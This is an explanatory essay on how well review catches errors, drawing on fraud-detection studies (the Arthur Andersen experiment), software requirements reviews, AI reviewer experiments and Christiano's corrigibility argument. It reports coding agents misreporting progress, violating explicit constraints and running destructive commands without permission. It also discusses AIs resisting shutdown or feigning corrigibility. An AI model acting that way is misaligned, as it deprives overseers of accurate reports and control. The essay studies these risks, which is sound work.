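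The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), another American regulator, reads companies' published accounts and asks questions about them. Financial Executives International (2020) describes a study of restatements that put the SEC's detection rate at about 34%, the share of cases in which the SEC had asked a question related to the error. This is closer to a true detection rate than the PCAOB's percentages are, because it compares errors found with errors known to exist. But it leaves out errors that nobody discovered. Some companies may also have restated their accounts only because the SEC asked, which would inflate the rate.

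### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated in their 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* that only a quarter of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They raised the estimate to a third in the version published in 2023.

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms in the world when its client Enron, an energy company, became the centre of an accounting scandal in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for problems they might later be blamed for. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were looking for the next Enron. Managers and directors also wanted to clear their companies of suspicion.

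The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other American companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted cases of misconduct that began before November 30, 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Andersen's collapse was unexpected, so the prospect of extra scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting these frauds.

They used four measures of misconduct:

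- Auditor-detected fraud covers shareholder lawsuits over alleged fraud that an auditor exposed, either directly or by qualifying the audit opinion.
- Restatements are corrections of published accounts, excluding those for simple clerical errors.
- Securities fraud covers shareholder lawsuits alleging that a company misled investors, whoever exposed it.
- Regulatory enforcement covers cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounting or auditing.

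None of these measures proves fraud. Companies nearly always settle such lawsuits out of court without admitting wrongdoing, and a restatement may correct an honest mistake. "Fraud" in this study therefore means alleged fraud or, for restatements, misreporting that may not have been deliberate.

### From two rates to an upper bound

The calculation starts from a basic rule of probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) ÷ Pr(caught given fraud)

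The left side is the share of companies that commit fraud. Researchers can observe the share that commit fraud and get caught, but not the detection rate, which is the last term. The Andersen experiment estimates the detection rate by comparing two groups.

Suppose a share f of companies in both groups commits fraud. Among the other companies, people catch a normal share d of the frauds, so the share of companies caught is f × d. Among former Andersen clients, people catch a larger share s, so the share caught is f × s. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown f:

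share of other companies caught ÷ share of former clients caught = d ÷ s

The ratio equals the normal detection rate if the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, but the normal rate is lower if it missed some. For example, if the ratio is 0.33 and the extra scrutiny exposed 80% of frauds, the normal detection rate is 26%.

The article gives the total number of cases and the ratio for each measure, from which one can work out the number in each group:

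| Measure | Former Andersen clients caught | Other companies caught | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor-detected fraud | 7 of 353 (2.0%) | 14 of 2,404 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Regulatory enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

The researchers' best estimate of the detection rate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. It combines only two of the four measures, auditor-detected fraud and restatements, because new auditors are most likely to uncover accounting problems. The ratios for the other two, securities fraud and regulatory enforcement, probably overstate the detection rate by more. New auditors are less likely to uncover something like price-fixing at the auction house Sotheby's, whose shareholders sued because it had not told them where its high revenues came from.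 The SEC also had little to gain from pursuing cases connected with an audit firm that no longer existed. Combining all four measures gives 0.38.

There are two more reasons to treat these figures as upper bounds. In about a quarter of cases, the Andersen partner in charge of the audit moved to another firm and took the client with them, which may have weakened the new scrutiny. The scandals also made regulators and auditors more alert to fraud everywhere, so the other companies were probably under closer scrutiny than usual.

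In the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck says that former Andersen clients had three times as much detected fraud as other companies. But 168 of the 189 cases behind the best estimate are restatements, so the estimate mostly describes misreporting, which may or may not have been deliberate. The estimate for auditor-detected fraud is similar but rests on only 21 cases. One more case among the former clients would lower it to 0.26, and one fewer would raise it to 0.34.

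### Whether Andersen's clients were worse

The upper bound holds only if Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. If they had committed one and a half times as much fraud, a ratio of 0.33 would be consistent with a normal detection rate of 50%. Given Andersen's reputation after Enron, this is the most obvious objection to the experiment.

The researchers tested this by comparing the two groups in 1998–2000, before the scandal, using the same four measures of misconduct and two formulas for detecting signs of manipulation in published accounts. Andersen's clients did not look worse on any of them, even after the researchers adjusted for the clients' higher debt and somewhat different industries. Another study had found that clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, managed their earnings more aggressively than clients of its local competitors. But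 when the researchers compared similar companies within Texas, they found no difference.

The comparison of caught frauds is weak evidence, because a lax auditor's clients could commit more fraud without more of them getting caught. The formulas are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone having discovered the fraud, but they can only detect manipulation that leaves traces in the published figures.

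Misconduct also came to light about equally often in the two groups in 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. One might expect Andersen's former clients to have kept getting caught more often if they had been unusually dishonest, and they should have had unusually few frauds left to expose if the scrutiny had only exposed them sooner.

The new auditors may have been stricter rather than more perceptive. Correcting a debatable judgement made under Andersen would have protected them if the company later got into trouble. Some of the extra restatements may therefore reflect disagreements between auditors rather than misstatements that everyone had missed. If so, the true detection rate for misstatements could be higher than a third.

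The experiment's results also varied for smaller companies, with ratios of 0.42 for restatements, 0.64 for regulatory enforcement and 0.29 for securities fraud. The securities fraud figure is probably low because lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company, so fewer frauds lead to a lawsuit in normal times.

Dividing the observed rate of misconduct by 0.33 gives an estimate of the total rate. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light, which implies that about 10% were committing it in total. For restatements, the same calculation raises the rate from 13.5% to 41%, though the researchers caution that many of these misstatements may have been minor.

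Most other estimates fall between 10% and 18%, so the 10% figure is at the low end. But Anastasia Zakolyukina's statistical model, which uses a broad definition of manipulation, suggests that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of manipulation is discovered. Estimates of undetected misconduct depend heavily on the definition and method.

All the frauds in the Andersen experiment began before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American audit rules and created the PCAOB, so the experiment can't show whether detection has improved since then.

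### Who exposes fraud

The one-third estimate covers detection by anyone, including journalists and employees. An earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), shows that auditors did little of this detection. It covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first revealed the fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press usually calls the whistleblower.

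In 64 of the 216 cases, the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Among the other 152, the shares were:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

(Most of the remaining cases came from financial analysts.)

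Auditors therefore exposed about 16 frauds, or 7% of all 216. If a third of frauds come to light and auditors expose 7% of those, then auditors publicly expose about one in 40 of all frauds. This figure is rough because it combines two studies with somewhat different samples.

It is also not the detection rate of an audit, because neither study counts misstatements that auditors got companies to correct before publication. Suppose the draft accounts of many companies contain 100 material misstatements, and auditors get 80 corrected. If a third of the remaining 20 are discovered later, a researcher who sees only published accounts will calculate a detection rate of 33%, even though auditors and others found about 87 of the original 100. The 80 is invented, but the corrections in audit files show that auditors catch many errors before publication.

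Dyck and colleagues found that the auditors' share of exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. A new auditing standard in 2002 also gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. There were few cases in either period, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but it suggests that auditors could have exposed more fraud before the scandals.

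Auditors had reasons to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out in another way and 5% of auditors of large companies in general. The company initiated the change in 91% of the cases where an auditor exposed a fraud and then lost the client. By contrast, employees who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. In health care, where such rewards are more common because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

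External auditors have an even smaller role in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by an association of fraud examiners. The survey covers 2,402 frauds against employers that the association's members investigated in 2024 and 2025. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, managers' reviews 13% and external audits no more than 3%.

That low figure is a poor measure of how well auditors examine financial statements, because only 6% of the cases involved fraud in those statements. In 90% of cases, people stole or misused their employer's assets. The median loss across all cases was $104,000, and many of the losses would be too small to affect an auditor's opinion. In the Norwegian audits, for example, the average materiality threshold was more than three times that median. The frauds that external auditors found had a median loss of over $300,000.

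Financial statement frauds are closer to what auditors are supposed to catch, and these lasted a median of 24 months before anyone discovered them. At a company with annual audits, a fraud that long would normally have gone through at least one audit undetected.

Employees supplied 55% of the tips ACFE recorded, and customers another 21%. They often have information that an audit file lacks. In 39% of the cases, the perpetrator had created false paper documents. An auditor who compares the ledger with a forged invoice will find that they match, but a warehouse worker may know the goods never arrived.

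## Whether review corrects a misunderstanding

Reviewers often need information from outside the work to correct a misunderstanding, just as auditors often do to expose a forged invoice. In the closest available experiment, which used AI reviewers, those who could read the delegator's request found nearly all the departures from it, while those who saw only the finished document missed some kinds almost every time, no matter how many times they checked.

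### From examination to repair

Consider again the bookkeeper who records each sale when the order arrives, although the company wants to record it on delivery. To keep this mistake out of the published accounts, a reviewer must examine an affected entry, see that it departs from what the company wanted, and work out why. The company must then correct all the affected entries in time. The rates in this example are invented:

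| Step | Chance of success, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer examines an affected entry | 95% | 95% |
| The reviewer sees that it is wrong | 50% | 48% |
| The reviewer traces it to the bookkeeper's misunderstanding | 60% | 29% |
| The company corrects all the entries before publishing | 70% | 20% |

This review prevents the harm one time in five. A detection rate would make it look more than twice as effective, because detection covers only the first two steps.

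Examining every entry would raise the chance that review corrects the misunderstanding only from 20% to 21%, whereas raising the chance of recognition from 50% to 90% would bring it to 36%. A one-off typing error, by contrast, will probably not appear in a sample of 60 invoices, but anyone who sees it can correct it without asking why it happened.

The later steps fail in practice. At Manji's start-up, for example, developers merged two AI-written changes without the fixes an engineer had required for approval. The steps can also happen in a different order. A supervisor might discover the misunderstanding by talking to the bookkeeper before looking at any entries.

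### Errors in written requirements

A misunderstanding can enter a software project through the requirements document, which describes what programmers should build. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996), Basili, Green and colleagues had professional developers at NASA search such documents for planted defects. One document described a cash machine, another described a parking garage, and two came from NASA's work on spaceflight software.

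The developers first used their usual review method. Two days later they learned to read from the perspective of a tester, a designer or a user. Those reading as testers wrote a test for each requirement and asked whether a programmer might interpret the requirement differently.

Each developer worked alone, and the researchers then combined the findings of three at a time. The last column of the table shows what three reviewers would find if they missed defects independently, calculated from the individual rates in the main 1995 experiment.

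| Documents and method | One reviewer | Three reviewers combined | Three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, usual method | 25% | 48% | 57% |
| General, three perspectives | 32% | 62% | 69% |
| NASA, usual method | 47% | 79% | 85% |
| NASA, three perspectives | 51% | 85% | 88% |

Reading from different perspectives helped groups more than individuals and brought reviewers somewhat closer to independence. But reviewers always used this method after the old one, and no comparison group used the old one twice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Years of experience in the assigned role made little difference.

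The conditions of the experiment mattered more than the method. In a 1994 pilot, individual developers found less than 14% of the defects in the NASA documents with either method. The researchers then shortened those documents, added training and moved the sessions from the developers' desks to a classroom. The 1995 participants, who were different people, found about half of the defects.

The researchers also made sure that the general description at the start of each document was correct, so that readers could judge the detailed requirements against it. The detection rates therefore apply to requirements that conflict with a correct account of the purpose, or that a reader can recognise as incomplete. As in Basili and Selby's experiment, the rates don't cover a document whose writer misunderstood the purpose.

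Testing has a similar weakness. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment in which three teams each wrote a program to shut down a nuclear reactor. Of the 104 faults in the programs, 12 came from the specification, mostly because it was incomplete or ambiguous and the programmers guessed wrong. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. The checks up to that point had removed 84 of the 92 other faults (91%) but only 2 of the 12 specification faults (17%).

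These are small numbers from one project, but another experiment had a similar result. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults in 20 versions of a program. Seven of the faults appeared in similar form in several versions. Most of the seven were trivial and easy to find by testing, and the only two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

### Reviewing without the original request

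Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, directly tested how much a reviewer needs to know about the request. The experiment used 47 public software design documents, and all the reviewers were AI models. For each document, one AI agent planted nine defects and another wrote a conversation in which a developer and an assistant agreed on the design.

Three of the nine defects were decisions from the conversation that the document left out. Three were conflicts with the conversation, such as a five-minute time limit where the developer had asked for 60 seconds. The other three were errors visible from the document alone, such as a claim that a program emits ten events next to a list of twelve. The same model reviewed each document three times with the conversation and three times without it.

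| Type of defect | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision left out | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Conflict with the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Error visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% results largely from the design, because Farrag discarded any conflict that a test reviewer had noticed without the conversation. But it accurately describes an important kind of misunderstanding. For example, five minutes is a reasonable time limit, and nothing in the document shows that the developer wanted something else.

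The decisions left out are more informative, because Farrag did not select them in this way. A reviewer can sometimes notice a gap without knowing what should fill it. If a design includes event logging but doesn't specify how it behaves during tests, a careful reader might ask whether the tests will write to the disk.

Reading the document again helped very little. If each reading had an independent 62.4% chance of finding each of these 141 omissions, three readings together would have found about 95% of them. They found 98, or 70%. The model found 79 omissions in all three readings and 43 in none, compared with about 34 and 7 expected if the readings were independent. When two readings had missed an omission, a third found it in only 11 of 140 cases, but a reviewer with the conversation found it in 121 of those cases.

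This is close to the all-or-nothing case in the sampling examples. Three people would probably differ more than three runs of one model, so repeating a review should help more when different people do it.

The high detection rates with the conversation may not carry over to ordinary work, because each decision appeared in the conversation once and clearly, while real discussions contain reversals and vague remarks. Length alone did not seem to matter much, since the model still found 92% of the omissions when the conversation was about 10,000 words long. Planted defects may also be easier to find than real ones. Farrag tested 11 documents with one real defect each, which developers had later corrected. The reviewer with a conversation found 3 and the one without found 4. These conversations contained no additional information, so the result is not evidence against providing one, but it does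 suggest that 88% is too optimistic for visible errors.

A reviewer may be able to supply some requirements from memory because they are common knowledge in a profession. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short programs and had AI models review them five times each without a specification. In the first experiment, the model found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. The second experiment used five bugs that counted as errors only under the conventions of a particular field, such as insurance or aviation. The model found three of them in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs. It never found the fifth, a wrong method for estimating interest rates between two known points.

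The third experiment gave five more bugs of this kind to four AI tools. One bug violated the medical coding rule that a code for an injury's external cause can't be the main diagnosis. All four tools missed it in every run. Another bug swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Only Google's Gemini found it, and it did so in every run. Anthropic's Claude stated in all five runs that the swapped values were correct.

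Someone who delegated the work and read such a review would be worse off than with no review, because the reviewer appears to have checked the rule. These experiments show how much detection can depend on whether the reviewer knows the rule. They were small, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test this idea, so the rates don't show how often AI reviewers fail in general.

In the first attempt at Zietsman's second experiment, comments in the code stated the correct conventions, so the model could check the code against them. Zietsman had to remove these statements to test the model's own knowledge. So even a one-line note of what the delegator wants may turn a misunderstanding into an ordinary error that a reviewer can see.

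### A colleague or the person who asked

Most organisations assign reviews to a colleague of the person who did the work. A colleague can follow the details but may misread the request in the same way. The best-known evidence on shared mistakes comes from programmers working separately, not from reviewers.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Some engineers had proposed running several separately written versions of a program side by side and taking a majority vote, assuming that the versions would rarely fail together.

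Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran them all on a million random cases. Every program gave correct results in at least 99% of the cases, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. By the article's formula, independent failures would have produced about 126 cases of two or more programs failing together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson had used a specification already corrected after an earlier experiment, and they attribute the shared faults to difficult parts of the problem and common misconceptions rather than to ambiguous wording. A student who checked for only one angle would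 probably have approved a colleague's program that did the same.

The students' mistakes had less in common than the number of joint failures suggests. Bishop points out that the program combines many conditions in a way that lets a correct result hide a wrong one. Even unrelated errors therefore tend to show up in the same cases. Critics also objected to the use of students, but neither point explains why several students made the same mistake in geometry.

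AI programmers also make the same mistakes as each other. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI agents from several companies wrote 48 acceptable programs from the original specification, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake concerned the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs, written by agents from different companies and in different languages, instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger.

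Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 cases on average, and groups of three on 131. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and without it their average would be about 173. In 68% of the possible groups of three, the majority was right every time. The other groups failed on about 416 cases on average, because in most of them at least two programs shared a mistake. Voting therefore protected well against unusual errors but hardly at all against common ones.

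People who read the same requirements separately can also expose an ambiguity by disagreeing. In another experiment that Bishop describes, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a reactor protection system. The researchers then compared the programs, and all the faults they found this way were due to omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five faults appeared in only one program each, and two appeared in two. Because the teams had usually guessed differently, the comparison showed where the requirements were unclear.

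The person who asked for the work knows its aim but may be unable to judge the details, which is often why they delegated it. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with AI coding agents. They found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to what the agent had done. In 27% of these, the agent had misread the request. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls.

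A developer can see that mistake on the screen without reading any code, but a wrong rule for rounding invoices might go unnoticed for months. The study counts only misunderstandings that the developer noticed and mentioned, so it can't show what share of all misunderstandings developers caught.

People who delegate work they can't follow may also rely on the agent's own account of it. In 23% of the episodes, the agent misreported its progress, for instance by announcing success too early. Such reports would do more damage if the person delegating weren't a programmer.

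In Google's Elephant-Goldfish tool, the subject of Farrag's experiment, an AI agent that has not seen the original conversation reads the design and explains in its own words what it would do. A delegator who can't evaluate the design may still notice the words "five minutes" in the explanation. Farrag did not test whether people catch more misunderstandings this way.

### The argument that an AI's mistakes will be corrected

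Some AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, rely on correction to fix an AI's misunderstandings of what people value, a much larger problem than pagination. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Paul Christiano called an AI "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its principal, the person or group it works for, wants it to do. By this definition, the bookkeeper who records sales too early because of an honest misunderstanding is aligned, and an AI could be wrong about what its principal values and still be aligned.

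This definition is useful only if such errors don't usually end in disaster. Christiano gave reasons for expecting that they won't in a 2017 essay, *Corrigibility*. The essay uses the word "corrigible" for an AI that helps people to find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in control. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. People want to be able to correct their AI, so an AI that is trying to satisfy their current preferences will let them do so.
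2. These preferences are easy to predict. An AI doesn't need a detailed understanding of human values to know that people want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie.
3. An AI that knows its picture of their values is imperfect also knows that they would prefer a better one, so it will help to improve that picture and will build successors that do the same.
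4. A whole range of imperfect starting points therefore leads towards acceptable behaviour, and designers don't have to get the AI's values exactly right.

Christiano calls this range a "broad basin of attraction." If it exists, an AI's developers need to get only a few simple things right at the start, and correction will fix many of their other mistakes.

Christiano also acknowledges that some mistakes do lead to disaster, and he claims only that it is possible to build an AI whose probable errors people can correct. He adds that an AI that learns to be corrigible from training may not remain corrigible in unfamiliar situations, a problem that requires a separate solution. His argument also doesn't cover an AI that accepts correction only as a means to its own long-term goals, because it may have a reason to resist if those goals differ even slightly from its principal's.

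Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the concept of corrigibility to AI research, doubted that the relevant judgements are as easy as they look to humans. He also worried that an AI could appear corrigible while it is weaker than people and behave in extreme ways once it becomes more capable. Christiano replied that predicting whether someone is being misled is easier than devising the deception, and that a more capable AI should be better at predicting what people would object to. They disagree about how AI systems generalise from their training, and studies of human reviewers can't settle that.

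Detection rates matter even when an AI is cooperative, because somebody must still notice if it misunderstands the principal's values. The principal may have to do this by reviewing the AI's work.

### How well the argument holds up

A consistent misunderstanding gives reviewers many chances to notice it. Suppose a reviewer has only a 5% chance of noticing each early sale, independently of the others. The chance of noticing at least one is 64% after 20 such entries and 95% after 60. One discovery can be enough to fix them all, whereas random typing errors must each be found separately.

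An agent can also ask about an unclear request if it is willing to. In 44% of the episodes in which a coding agent misread the request, Tang and colleagues attributed the mistake to a request that left out something important. A question would probably have prevented some of these. In later experiments with independently written programs, which Bishop reviewed, the organisers introduced a rule that they would send any clarification of the specification to every team and check that the teams acted on it. In the first of these experiments, only two of the 93 faults were shared faults related to the specification. In the second, no such faults remained after acceptance testing, but that experiment also had a better specification and much more testing, so the rule doesn't fully explain the result.

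Asking questions did not always prevent misunderstandings. In an earlier NASA experiment, teams asked an average of 150 questions each, but misunderstandings of the specification and the problem were so common that groups of three programs still failed about a quarter as often as single programs. Programmers ask about what they find unclear, so they have no reason to ask about a sentence they have confidently misread. Zietsman's fuel reserves example is similar, since the model's output contained the wrong rule, stated as fact.

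The calculation for repeated chances also assumes that each miss is an independent lapse of attention, so it doesn't apply to a reviewer who shares the bookkeeper's misunderstanding. Farrag's AI reviewers gained little from rereading. Another check helps most when it comes from someone with different knowledge, such as a customer who complains about an invoice.

When an agent produces more, it does more damage before a reviewer discovers the problem. A reviewer who notices 5% of the affected entries they examine will have to examine 20 of them on average to discover the problem. If they examine one entry in ten, the agent will have made about 200 wrong entries by then. If the agent becomes ten times as productive and the reviewer's time stays the same, discovering the problem will take just as long, but the agent will have made about 2,000 wrong entries. The company studied by He and colleagues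 shows that the number of reviewers can easily fall behind AI output.

How much 2,000 wrong entries matter depends on whether someone can undo them. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of the episodes wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust but caused no irreversible damage to their systems. That supports Christiano's argument in the case of programming, where people can usually restore an earlier version. But some agents ran destructive commands without permission, including changes to cloud systems that could have deleted users' data. The 90.5% figure also doesn't account for damage that nobody had noticed by the end of the conversation. For an act such as publishing a private document, a single mistake may do all the harm, and a review afterwards comes too late to prevent it.

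Some misunderstandings also weaken the process that is supposed to correct them. A bookkeeper who wrongly believes that the owner hates interruptions will stop asking questions and shorten the monthly report, so the owner will have fewer chances to discover any other misunderstanding. An AI with a similar belief could sincerely try to please its principal and still keep them poorly informed. Christiano's second step is that an AI can easily avoid this kind of error. That is plausible for the off button and for outright lies, but less so for deciding which of many details a busy person would want to hear about.

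### How AI agents differ from human workers

Most of the people in the code review studies were willing to have their work corrected, but an AI might not be. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, explains that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist changes, because being shut down would make the goal harder to achieve. It proposes a way to construct goals without this problem and tests it in simple simulated worlds and through written instructions to language models. If such methods fail, the evidence on fraud is a better comparison than code review, because people who commit fraud try to hide it from reviewers. The estimate from Arthur Andersen's collapse was that at most about a third of frauds come to light.

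The software and audit experiments also used errors that could be checked against a definite right answer. An auditor can determine when to record a sale by reading the accounting rules and the delivery records. There may be no such record of a principal's values, and principals may not know what they want until they see a result they dislike. Reviewers therefore probably catch a smaller share of errors about values than these studies report, unless those errors have obvious consequences.

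A misunderstanding in a popular AI model may also affect thousands of customers at once, while a bookkeeper's affects one company. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that switching to another company's model won't always help. But having thousands of customers creates many more chances for someone to notice the mistake, and the developer may be able to correct every copy with a single update, whereas human workers would each need retraining.

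Corrections made in conversation may not last. Tang and colleagues found that problems tended to persist from one session to the next in the same project. The problems may have had a lasting cause, such as confusing code, but an agent that doesn't remember earlier sessions can also repeat a mistake the developer has already corrected, whereas a bookkeeper would normally remember the correction. Developers can write the correction into instructions that the agent reads every session, but the agent may not follow them. In 38% of the episodes, it had violated an explicit constraint.

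In other respects, AI agents are easier to check than people. An organisation can keep the whole conversation in which a person explained the task and give it to the reviewer, as Farrag did. It can also test for a misunderstanding before the agent does any real work. A company could give an AI bookkeeper a hundred invented orders, some of them delivered after the end of the year, and see which sales it records. Giving a human bookkeeper the same kind of test every week would be expensive and probably insulting. The test would reveal the error at once if its designer knew that delivery dates matter.
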